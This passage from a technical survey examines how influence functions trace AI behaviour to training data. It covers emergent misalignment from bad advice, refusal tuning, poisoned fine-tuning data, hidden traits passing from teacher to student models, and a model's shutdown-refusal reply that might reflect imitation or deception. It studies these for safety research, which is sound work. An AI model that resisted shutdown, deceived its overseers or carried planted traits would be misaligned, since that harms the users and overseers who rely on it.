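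The two studies also seem to differ on the effect of model size. Chang and colleagues found that influential texts were more likely to state the fact as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, whereas Ruis and colleagues found fewer answers in the influential texts for their larger model. The results aren't directly comparable. Only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same for both of Ruis and colleagues' models, and they chose the questions so that each model got half of them wrong.

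### Rewriting influential examples

Someone who finds an influential training example may want to edit it, not just delete it. An influence score predicts the effect of changing an example's weight, and the effect of an edit can be very different. In the linear approximation, replacing an example z with a new version z′ changes the query by

[I(z) − I(z′)] / N.

The original example's score gives only the first term. Suppose the query is a loss, the original scores 0.2, and the rewritten version would score 3. Deleting the original should raise the loss by 0.2/N, but replacing it with the rewritten version should lower the loss by 2.8/N, a change 14 times as large in the opposite direction.

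Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared reweighting training examples with rewriting their responses. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples and studied whether the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to pick the 1,600 examples predicted to encourage this behaviour most ("helpful") and the 1,600 predicted to discourage it most ("harmful"). They then retrained the models after deleting the chosen examples, doubling their weight or replacing their responses.

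Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Varying the weight given to the examples didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Replacing the examples' responses with statements such as "I cannot provide a reliable answer" worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer.

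| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35 | 39 | 43 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48 | 48 | 56 | 63 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42 | 47 | 63 | 49 |
| OLMo2-7B | 47 | 50 | 60 | 63 |

Rewriting influential examples worked better than rewriting random ones in every case, but it also made the models refuse answerable questions more often. For OLMo2-7B, the share of refusals that were appropriate fell from 77% to 71% when Luo and colleagues rewrote the helpful examples, and to 68% when they rewrote the harmful ones.

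They found a similar contrast when they repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, OLMo2-7B's safety score was 0.841 with the original data. Doubling the weight of the examples scored as helpful lowered it to 0.816, and doubling the weight of those scored as harmful raised it to 0.863, the opposite of what the attribution scores predicted. Rewriting the helpful examples to encourage compliance lowered it to 0.416, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.631.

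The influence scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, but not for predicting the effect of a change in weight. The sign of a score also seems unreliable in this setting. Between 12% and 15% of Gemma3-4B's most harmful examples were among the most helpful examples for each of the other models, whereas two random sets of this size would share about 2.5% of their examples.

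Deletion failed here but worked in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, and the reason isn't obvious, since both studies removed about 2.5% of the data. One difference is that the grammar models learned everything from the corpus under study, over many passes, whereas Luo and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models for one pass. Those models may already have learned when to decline. The query was also less closely tied to the outcome, because it measured the probability of short, prepared refusals, while the outcome depended on whether another language model judged the actual answers to be refusals.

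### Relevance, rank order and size

These tests measure three different things, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

| What the test measures | How researchers measured it | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Topical relevance | Whether top-ranked texts have the expected property, category or answer | High for some grammar, low for facts, very poor in Li and colleagues' harmful-data test |
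| Rank order | Whether removing or reweighting top-ranked texts has more effect than doing the same to random ones | Clear for grammar, weak and inconsistent for refusals |
| Size of effect | Whether the predicted change equals the measured change | Not tested in any of these studies |

Relevance alone is not enough to judge an attribution method. BM25 found reflexives perfectly, but in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, removing the sentences it ranked highest harmed the model less than removing those that influence functions ranked highest. A method can also score poorly on relevance tests because it finds useful texts that nobody expected.

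Removal experiments provide better evidence about rank order, but only at a coarse level. They show that the chosen group of texts mattered more than a random group, but they don't show whether the first text in the list mattered more than the thousandth.

To test the size of an effect, researchers would add up the scores of the removed texts, divide by N, and compare the result with the measured change in the query. The normalised scores in most of these studies can't be used this way, because dividing by the size of the gradient removes the scale of the prediction. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* states that its retraining doesn't validate the magnitude of the scores.

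## What safety conclusions the estimates can support

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives dangerous advice. A researcher ranks its training examples by their influence on that advice and concludes that the top-ranked examples taught the model to give it. The conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The query captures the behaviour.
2. The score tracks the effect of changing the data.
3. The ranking is stable across samples, seeds and settings.
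4. The examples searched include the cause.
5. The finding carries over to the model in use.

If each of the five premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three.

### Fiction and the refusal to be shut down

One of the first safety conclusions drawn from influence scores on a large language model concerned the shutdown dialogue. Besides the story about Hal, the top texts for the 52-billion-parameter model included a scene with a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. The top text from the keyword-filtered search was a monologue about chronic illness in which body parts argue with one another. Grosse and colleagues saw a common theme of wanting to go on living. From this and other role-playing queries, they inferred that such replies probably come from imitating behaviour in the training data rather than from sophisticated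 planning.

The model's reply alone isn't enough to answer that question. Grosse and colleagues note that a model could produce the same output by repeating memorised passages, by creatively combining what it knows, or by deceptively giving whatever answer seems unthreatening. They thought deception was very unlikely in models of that time, but hard to rule out directly.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" presents limited evidence that the model's reply imitated stories like the one about Hal. The paper checks EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman response, but it doesn't test a model trained without such stories. It also reports that influence was spread over many texts. The paper treats this as evidence against direct memorisation, but it also means that a few striking stories explain only part of the reply. The researchers identified the common theme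 after seeing the list of most influential texts. A stricter test would mix those texts with other fiction and ask readers who don't know the influence scores which ones share the theme.

Imitation is still a plausible explanation, but high influence scores for stories about survival would not rule out planning. A model could learn what to say from fiction and learn to plan from other texts.

### Removing bad advice and retraining

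Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested their attribution scores by retraining. To study emergent misalignment, they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B for one pass over 5,900 examples of bad career advice, such as telling a mobile developer to wait for an invitation to join NASA as a lead scientist. They then asked the model 44 questions, mostly on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to put out burning oil. A second model, Qwen 3 32B, rated ten answers to each question on a scale from 0 to 9, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. Qwen rated more than 95% of answers as aligned before fine-tuning and about 45% as misaligned afterwards.

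To build the query, Paulo and colleagues had the misaligned model answer each question ten times. They weighted each answer's gradient by its rating minus the average rating for that question, so the query contrasts worse answers with better answers to the same question.

They then removed a fifth of the training examples and fine-tuned the original model again. They did this 12 times for each filter, with four random initialisations and three data orders. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that judges how harmful a request or response is from its text alone. WildGuard labelled all the examples unsafe, so they used its log-probabilities for the ranking.

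| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | almost unchanged |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The 12 models gave 5,280 answers per filter. If the answers were independent, sampling them would add a standard error of only about 0.7 percentage points. Differences between training runs add more noise, but the 12 repeats reduce that too, so the filter's effect is probably real, though modest. Even with the 1,180 most influential examples removed, the model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

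The results were similar for bad advice about cars and education. Ranking examples by length or training loss had almost no effect, so the influence scores probably reflected more than how short or surprising a text was.

EK-FAC did only slightly better than plain gradient similarity, so the experiment supports using gradients to rank examples much more than it supports the curvature approximation. The difference may be small because fine-tuning lasted only about 370 updates. Short training has an effect similar to strong damping, which makes the inverse curvature matter less.

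WildGuard did poorly even though it could recognise bad advice. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with about 92% for EK-FAC. Yet removing EK-FAC's top fifth lowered misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's. Some bad examples contribute much more to misalignment than others, and a classifier that only separates good from bad won't identify those examples.

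### Why the least influential examples were still harmful

Training on low-influence examples alone produced a misaligned model. This is evidence against the idea that the least influential fifth of the examples were protecting the model, even though removing them made it worse.

Both results make sense because an influence score describes a small change to a model that has already learned from the whole dataset. Suppose training on four fifths of the examples alone would make a model misbehave 50% of the time, and training on the other fifth alone would make it misbehave 25% of the time. If the combined rate is the weighted average, training on the full dataset gives a rate of 45%. Removing the weaker fifth raises the rate to 50%, so a correct influence score would mark those examples as reducing misalignment. But training on them alone would raise the rate from below 5% to 25%.

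The examples fit this explanation. Many of the most influential ones contain absurd advice stated with complete confidence, such as telling a future copywriter to rely solely on a spellchecker. In one of the least influential, an experienced analyst asks for rigorous training in risk analysis and gets a recommendation for a beginner's Excel course. That is poor advice, but a model trained only on examples like it would probably behave less badly than one trained on the full set.

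The amount of data matters too. Training on one selected 5% of the examples led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while training on another 5% led to only 20%. When Paulo and colleagues repeated examples to keep the number of updates constant, the top 1% reproduced most of the misalignment and the bottom 1% caused almost none. A few dozen examples may be nearly harmless, but a low rank within a harmful dataset does not by itself show that an example is safe.

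Part of the difference may come from how well the model learned to give bad advice. Training on only the least influential fifth of the data lowered the rate of bad answers within the training domain from about 95% to just under 80%.

### The query and the judge

Paulo and colleagues used the same questions and the same judge to build the query and evaluate the retrained models. The filter could therefore have targeted quirks of the test instead of misalignment in general.

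To test whether the choice of questions mattered, the query was built from only half of them, and its scores predicted misalignment on the full set about as well as those from the full query. Queries built from one type of question, such as everyday advice, also worked for other types.

The judge is harder to check. Its ratings had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of GPT-4.1-mini, but two language models can make the same mistakes. If both rated polite but dangerous advice as safe, the query would not identify the examples that teach such advice, and the evaluation would not detect the problem either. Human ratings of a few hundred answers could reveal such errors.

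### The order of the ranking

To test whether the scores were informative beyond the extremes, Paulo and colleagues divided the ranked examples into ten equal groups and trained on each group separately. Training on the most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate 20 points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth gave a rate 20 points lower. In the groups between, the rate mostly fell as influence fell. This tests rank order better than removing one large group does, because it also covers the middle of the list, but it doesn't test the predicted size of any effect.

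Success on one behaviour doesn't guarantee success on another. In Luo and colleagues' study of refusals, doubling the weight of supposedly helpful examples had the opposite of the predicted effect. Coalson, Bae and colleagues found in *IF-GUIDE* that standard influence functions were ineffective at finding harmful training records, so they developed a version that scores individual tokens.

An example's effect can also depend on the rest of the training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned models on poisoned examples that had little effect on their own. When they added clean examples that contrasted with the poisoned ones, the models learned the unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, this raised the rate of misaligned responses to a particular type of prompt from 7%, which was similar to the rate before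 fine-tuning, to 16%. An influence score, or even a retraining test, from one dataset may therefore poorly predict the same examples' effect in another.

### Stability across seeds

When Paulo and colleagues computed influence on models trained with different seeds, the scores had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85 between seeds. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, two seeds would share about two thirds of their top fifth of examples but only about two fifths of their top 1%. The scores are stable enough for choosing a large group of examples to filter, but not for identifying the single most important example. Averaging scores over several seeds would make them more stable.

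A ranking that is stable across seeds can still be wrong, because every run may use the same strong damping, the same answer format in the query or the same biased judge. Researchers therefore also need to vary these settings. If the top examples change when the damping falls by a factor of ten, a claim based on those examples needs support from a retraining test.

### Causes outside the search

Paulo and colleagues scored every fine-tuning example, but one explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona the model learned earlier. If so, the texts that formed the persona are also part of the cause, and ranking the career advice used for fine-tuning could not find them.

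Searches of pretraining data usually have much larger gaps, because researchers score only a sample or the texts that pass a keyword filter. They can estimate part of the gap by checking how many documents of a known, relevant kind pass the filter. For example, researchers looking for the origins of self-preservation should report how much fiction about artificial minds their search included.

### Other models

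The finding that bad advice causes misalignment carried over to other models much better than the ranking of examples did. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and all of them became more misaligned. For every model, removing the fifth of examples ranked most influential for that model led to less misalignment than removing the fifth ranked least influential.

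But the models' scores differed on which examples mattered most. For the car advice, the rank correlation between most models' scores was between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and education advice, it was sometimes negative. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data with another model's scores, the difference between removing the top fifth and removing the bottom fifth was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. For Qwen 2.5 7B, scores from the 14B version produced only half the difference that the 7B model's own scores did. Scores didn't consistently transfer better within a model family than between families.

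This is a problem for a developer who wants to score data on a small model and use the results for a large one. The scores may still help, but to check whether they do, the developer would need to retrain the large model, or at least a model much closer to it. The same applies if the deployed model was trained further after the scores were computed.

### Traits spread thinly through harmless-looking data

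Attribution is much harder when no single training example displays the unwanted behaviour. This can happen in distillation, where developers train a student model on a teacher model's responses. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes research in which a student model picked up unwanted traits, such as a preference for owls, even after researchers had scrubbed those traits from the training data.

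In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda address the problem of tracing such inherited traits. They cite earlier work by Conmy in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed from teacher to student even after the documents that obviously showed the trait were filtered out. They say that a language-model judge can work well when the documents make the behaviour obvious, but that attribution becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and distributed.

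A researcher could discover that a dataset carries a trait without being able to say which responses carry it. Suppose 10,000 responses contribute equally to the trait. Even a perfect method could not rank one above another, and removing any hundred would remove only about 1% of the effect. Now suppose the noise in each response's score is ten times as large as its true contribution. The individual scores are then useless, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise by a factor of 100, which leaves a signal ten times as large as the noise.

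Rosser and colleagues tested their GradDiff method on phantom transfer, in which a student trained on a biased teacher's responses to an open-ended task picks up the bias even after researchers filter out the responses that mention it. GradDiff identified the planted trait without supervision. However, they had both poisoned and clean datasets, and a developer who inherits an unknown trait may have no clean version for comparison.

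Much simpler methods than influence scores can also help identify hidden biases. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) used text embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers based on their meaning, to discover the topic of the hidden bias. Filters based on pattern matching or language models had failed to remove the bias reliably, even when researchers specified what it was. The study first used a clean dataset as a baseline, then estimated the signal in more realistic cases where the attacker's model might be unknown. Embeddings don't show which responses affected the student, but a gradient method should outperform them before anyone relies on it to identify a hidden trait.

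Filtering may also fail for several reasons. The Alignment Forum post *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* lists several hypotheses, including that the filter misses very mild examples of the trait and that the model learns the trait subliminally from unrelated data. A more sensitive classifier might catch the mild examples, but it would not help if the signal had nothing to do with the meaning of the text.

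Long and Paulo (2026) removed the teacher altogether in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*. They trained Llama-3.2-1B to continue lists of numbers, with random numbers as the correct answers. They estimated how much training on each number pushed the model towards naming the elephant as its favourite animal, then retrained the model with some of the numbers excluded from the loss.

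The untrained model named the elephant 17% of the time, and training on all the numbers barely changed this rate. Training without the 27% of numbers that had the most anti-elephant scores raised it to 80%. Excluding the same share of pro-elephant numbers lowered it to nearly zero, while excluding random numbers had almost no effect. These rates are averages over five seeds. The most effective numbers varied between models, and even between seeds and data orders for the same training recipe.

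In this experiment, the model already favoured elephants before it was trained on any of the numbers. The numbers' small effects cancelled out in the full dataset, but removing selected numbers left a net effect that lowered the elephant rate from 17% to nearly zero. A researcher who saw only that drop might wrongly conclude that the removed numbers had caused the preference. A removal test shows that the selection matters, but a researcher also needs to compare the model before and after training on the full dataset to know whether the data caused the behaviour.

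### Detecting contaminated code prompts

Some safety uses need fewer premises because they don't trace behaviour to training data at all. Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, wanted to detect batches of prompts that lead a model to write insecure code. Their method, CodeSIFT, works as follows:

1. Generate code for each prompt.
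2. Estimate how far the model's parameters would move if it trained on that code, using the length of H⁻¹∇L.
3. Compare the scores for the batch with those for a reference set of harmless prompts.

The idea is that code which conflicts with what the model normally writes should require a larger movement. The score has no query, so the method doesn't need a description of the vulnerability. On three code models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the area under the ROC curve reached 0.98 when a moderate or high share of the prompts was malicious, meaning that in the best case a contaminated batch scored higher than a clean one 98% of the time. Tools that search the code for known vulnerabilities did much worse, and in several cases ranked clean batches as more suspicious.

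Quinzan and colleagues used a very rough curvature matrix, omitting EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction and keeping only one of K-FAC's two factors for each layer. Their test can still work when the predicted movements are far from accurate, because it only compares a batch's scores with those of the reference set.

Small amounts of contamination are harder to detect. Suppose malicious prompts score two standard deviations above harmless ones on average, and the test compares the average scores of batches of 100 prompts. If 50 of the prompts are malicious, the batch average rises by about ten standard errors. If only five are malicious, it rises by about one standard error, which could easily be chance.

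The score could also be high for anything unfamiliar, such as harmless code in a rare programming language. Testing harmless batches from new domains would show whether this happens. A high score is therefore a good reason to examine a batch, but it doesn't show which prompts are malicious or where the model learned to write insecure code.

### Five claims, from least to most demanding

The amount of evidence a researcher needs depends on what they want to claim.

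| Claim | Error that would overturn it | Check that would expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| These texts are worth inspecting | Noise or large gradients fill the list with irrelevant texts | Blind comparison with random texts and keyword results |
| Filtering these texts will reduce the behaviour | Biased curvature or a poor query reverses the order of groups | Retraining without the top, bottom and random groups |
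| These texts caused the behaviour | The score credits texts that merely resemble the cause | Removing matched groups, and comparing with the model before training |
| These texts did not cause it | Damping, truncation or redundancy makes a real effect look small | Planting known causes and removing the whole suspected group |
| This internal feature is unimportant | The quadratic approximation misses large or joint effects | Removing features together and judging complete answers |

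**Finding leads** is the easiest use to justify because a wrong lead wastes only some reading time. Sindlinger and colleagues found relevant texts on average, although the results varied with the phenomenon, the model's scale and the method. A list in which 20% of the texts are relevant is still useful if only 1% of random texts are. When individual scores are too noisy, a researcher can look for leads among groups of documents, as Matlin and colleagues did, and use unlearning as a first check.

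**Choosing data to filter** requires estimates that rank large groups of texts correctly, but not accurate scores for single texts. Paulo and colleagues' results support using the estimates to filter bad advice. A developer should still compare the filter with methods that need less compute, since the simplest projection worked well on real conversations in Kowal and colleagues' study. The developer should also measure the retrained model's useful abilities, because a filter can reduce harmful answers by making the model refuse more often.

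If filtering out a group of texts reduces misalignment, that doesn't show what about the texts caused it. Suppose the top group contains bad advice in an unusually confident tone. Removing it might reduce misalignment because of the advice, the tone or both. To separate these explanations, a researcher could remove an equally large group of confident but harmless texts, then rewrite the bad advice in a more cautious tone. If neither change reduces misalignment but removing the bad advice does, the case for the advice as the cause is much stronger. If removing a group lowers misalignment from 45% to 40%, the group contributed to the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it.

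**Ruling out a cause** is harder because redundancy, compression and strong damping can all give a real cause a low score. Researchers can estimate how often the pipeline misses real causes by planting documents known to produce a similar behaviour. If the pipeline finds the planted cause in all 20 independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is still about 14%, and that bound applies only to causes that resemble the planted ones.

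Retraining without the suspected group is more direct, but it can't prove that the effect is exactly zero. With 12 runs for each dataset and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 2.4 points on either side. A result of "no change" would therefore be consistent with a rise or fall of two points. That precision may be acceptable for a common behaviour, but it is almost useless for a catastrophic behaviour that occurs in one answer in a thousand.

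**Declaring a feature unimportant** needs the broadest evidence, because the claim covers every prompt on which the feature might matter and every combination with other features. Two features can each have a Fisher score of exactly zero even though either one is enough to trigger a refusal. If 32 features are active on a token, there are 496 pairs and 4,960 groups of three to consider. The feature may also matter only for a rare token that never appeared in the samples, or it may affect an early word that changes the rest of the answer.

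Computing the expectation over tokens exactly would reveal the sampling error, and removing groups of related features would reveal some of their joint effects. The researcher also needs prompts on which the dangerous behaviour occurs and complete answers from the altered model. Even then, reporting that removing the feature had no detectable effect on those prompts is safer than calling the feature unimportant.
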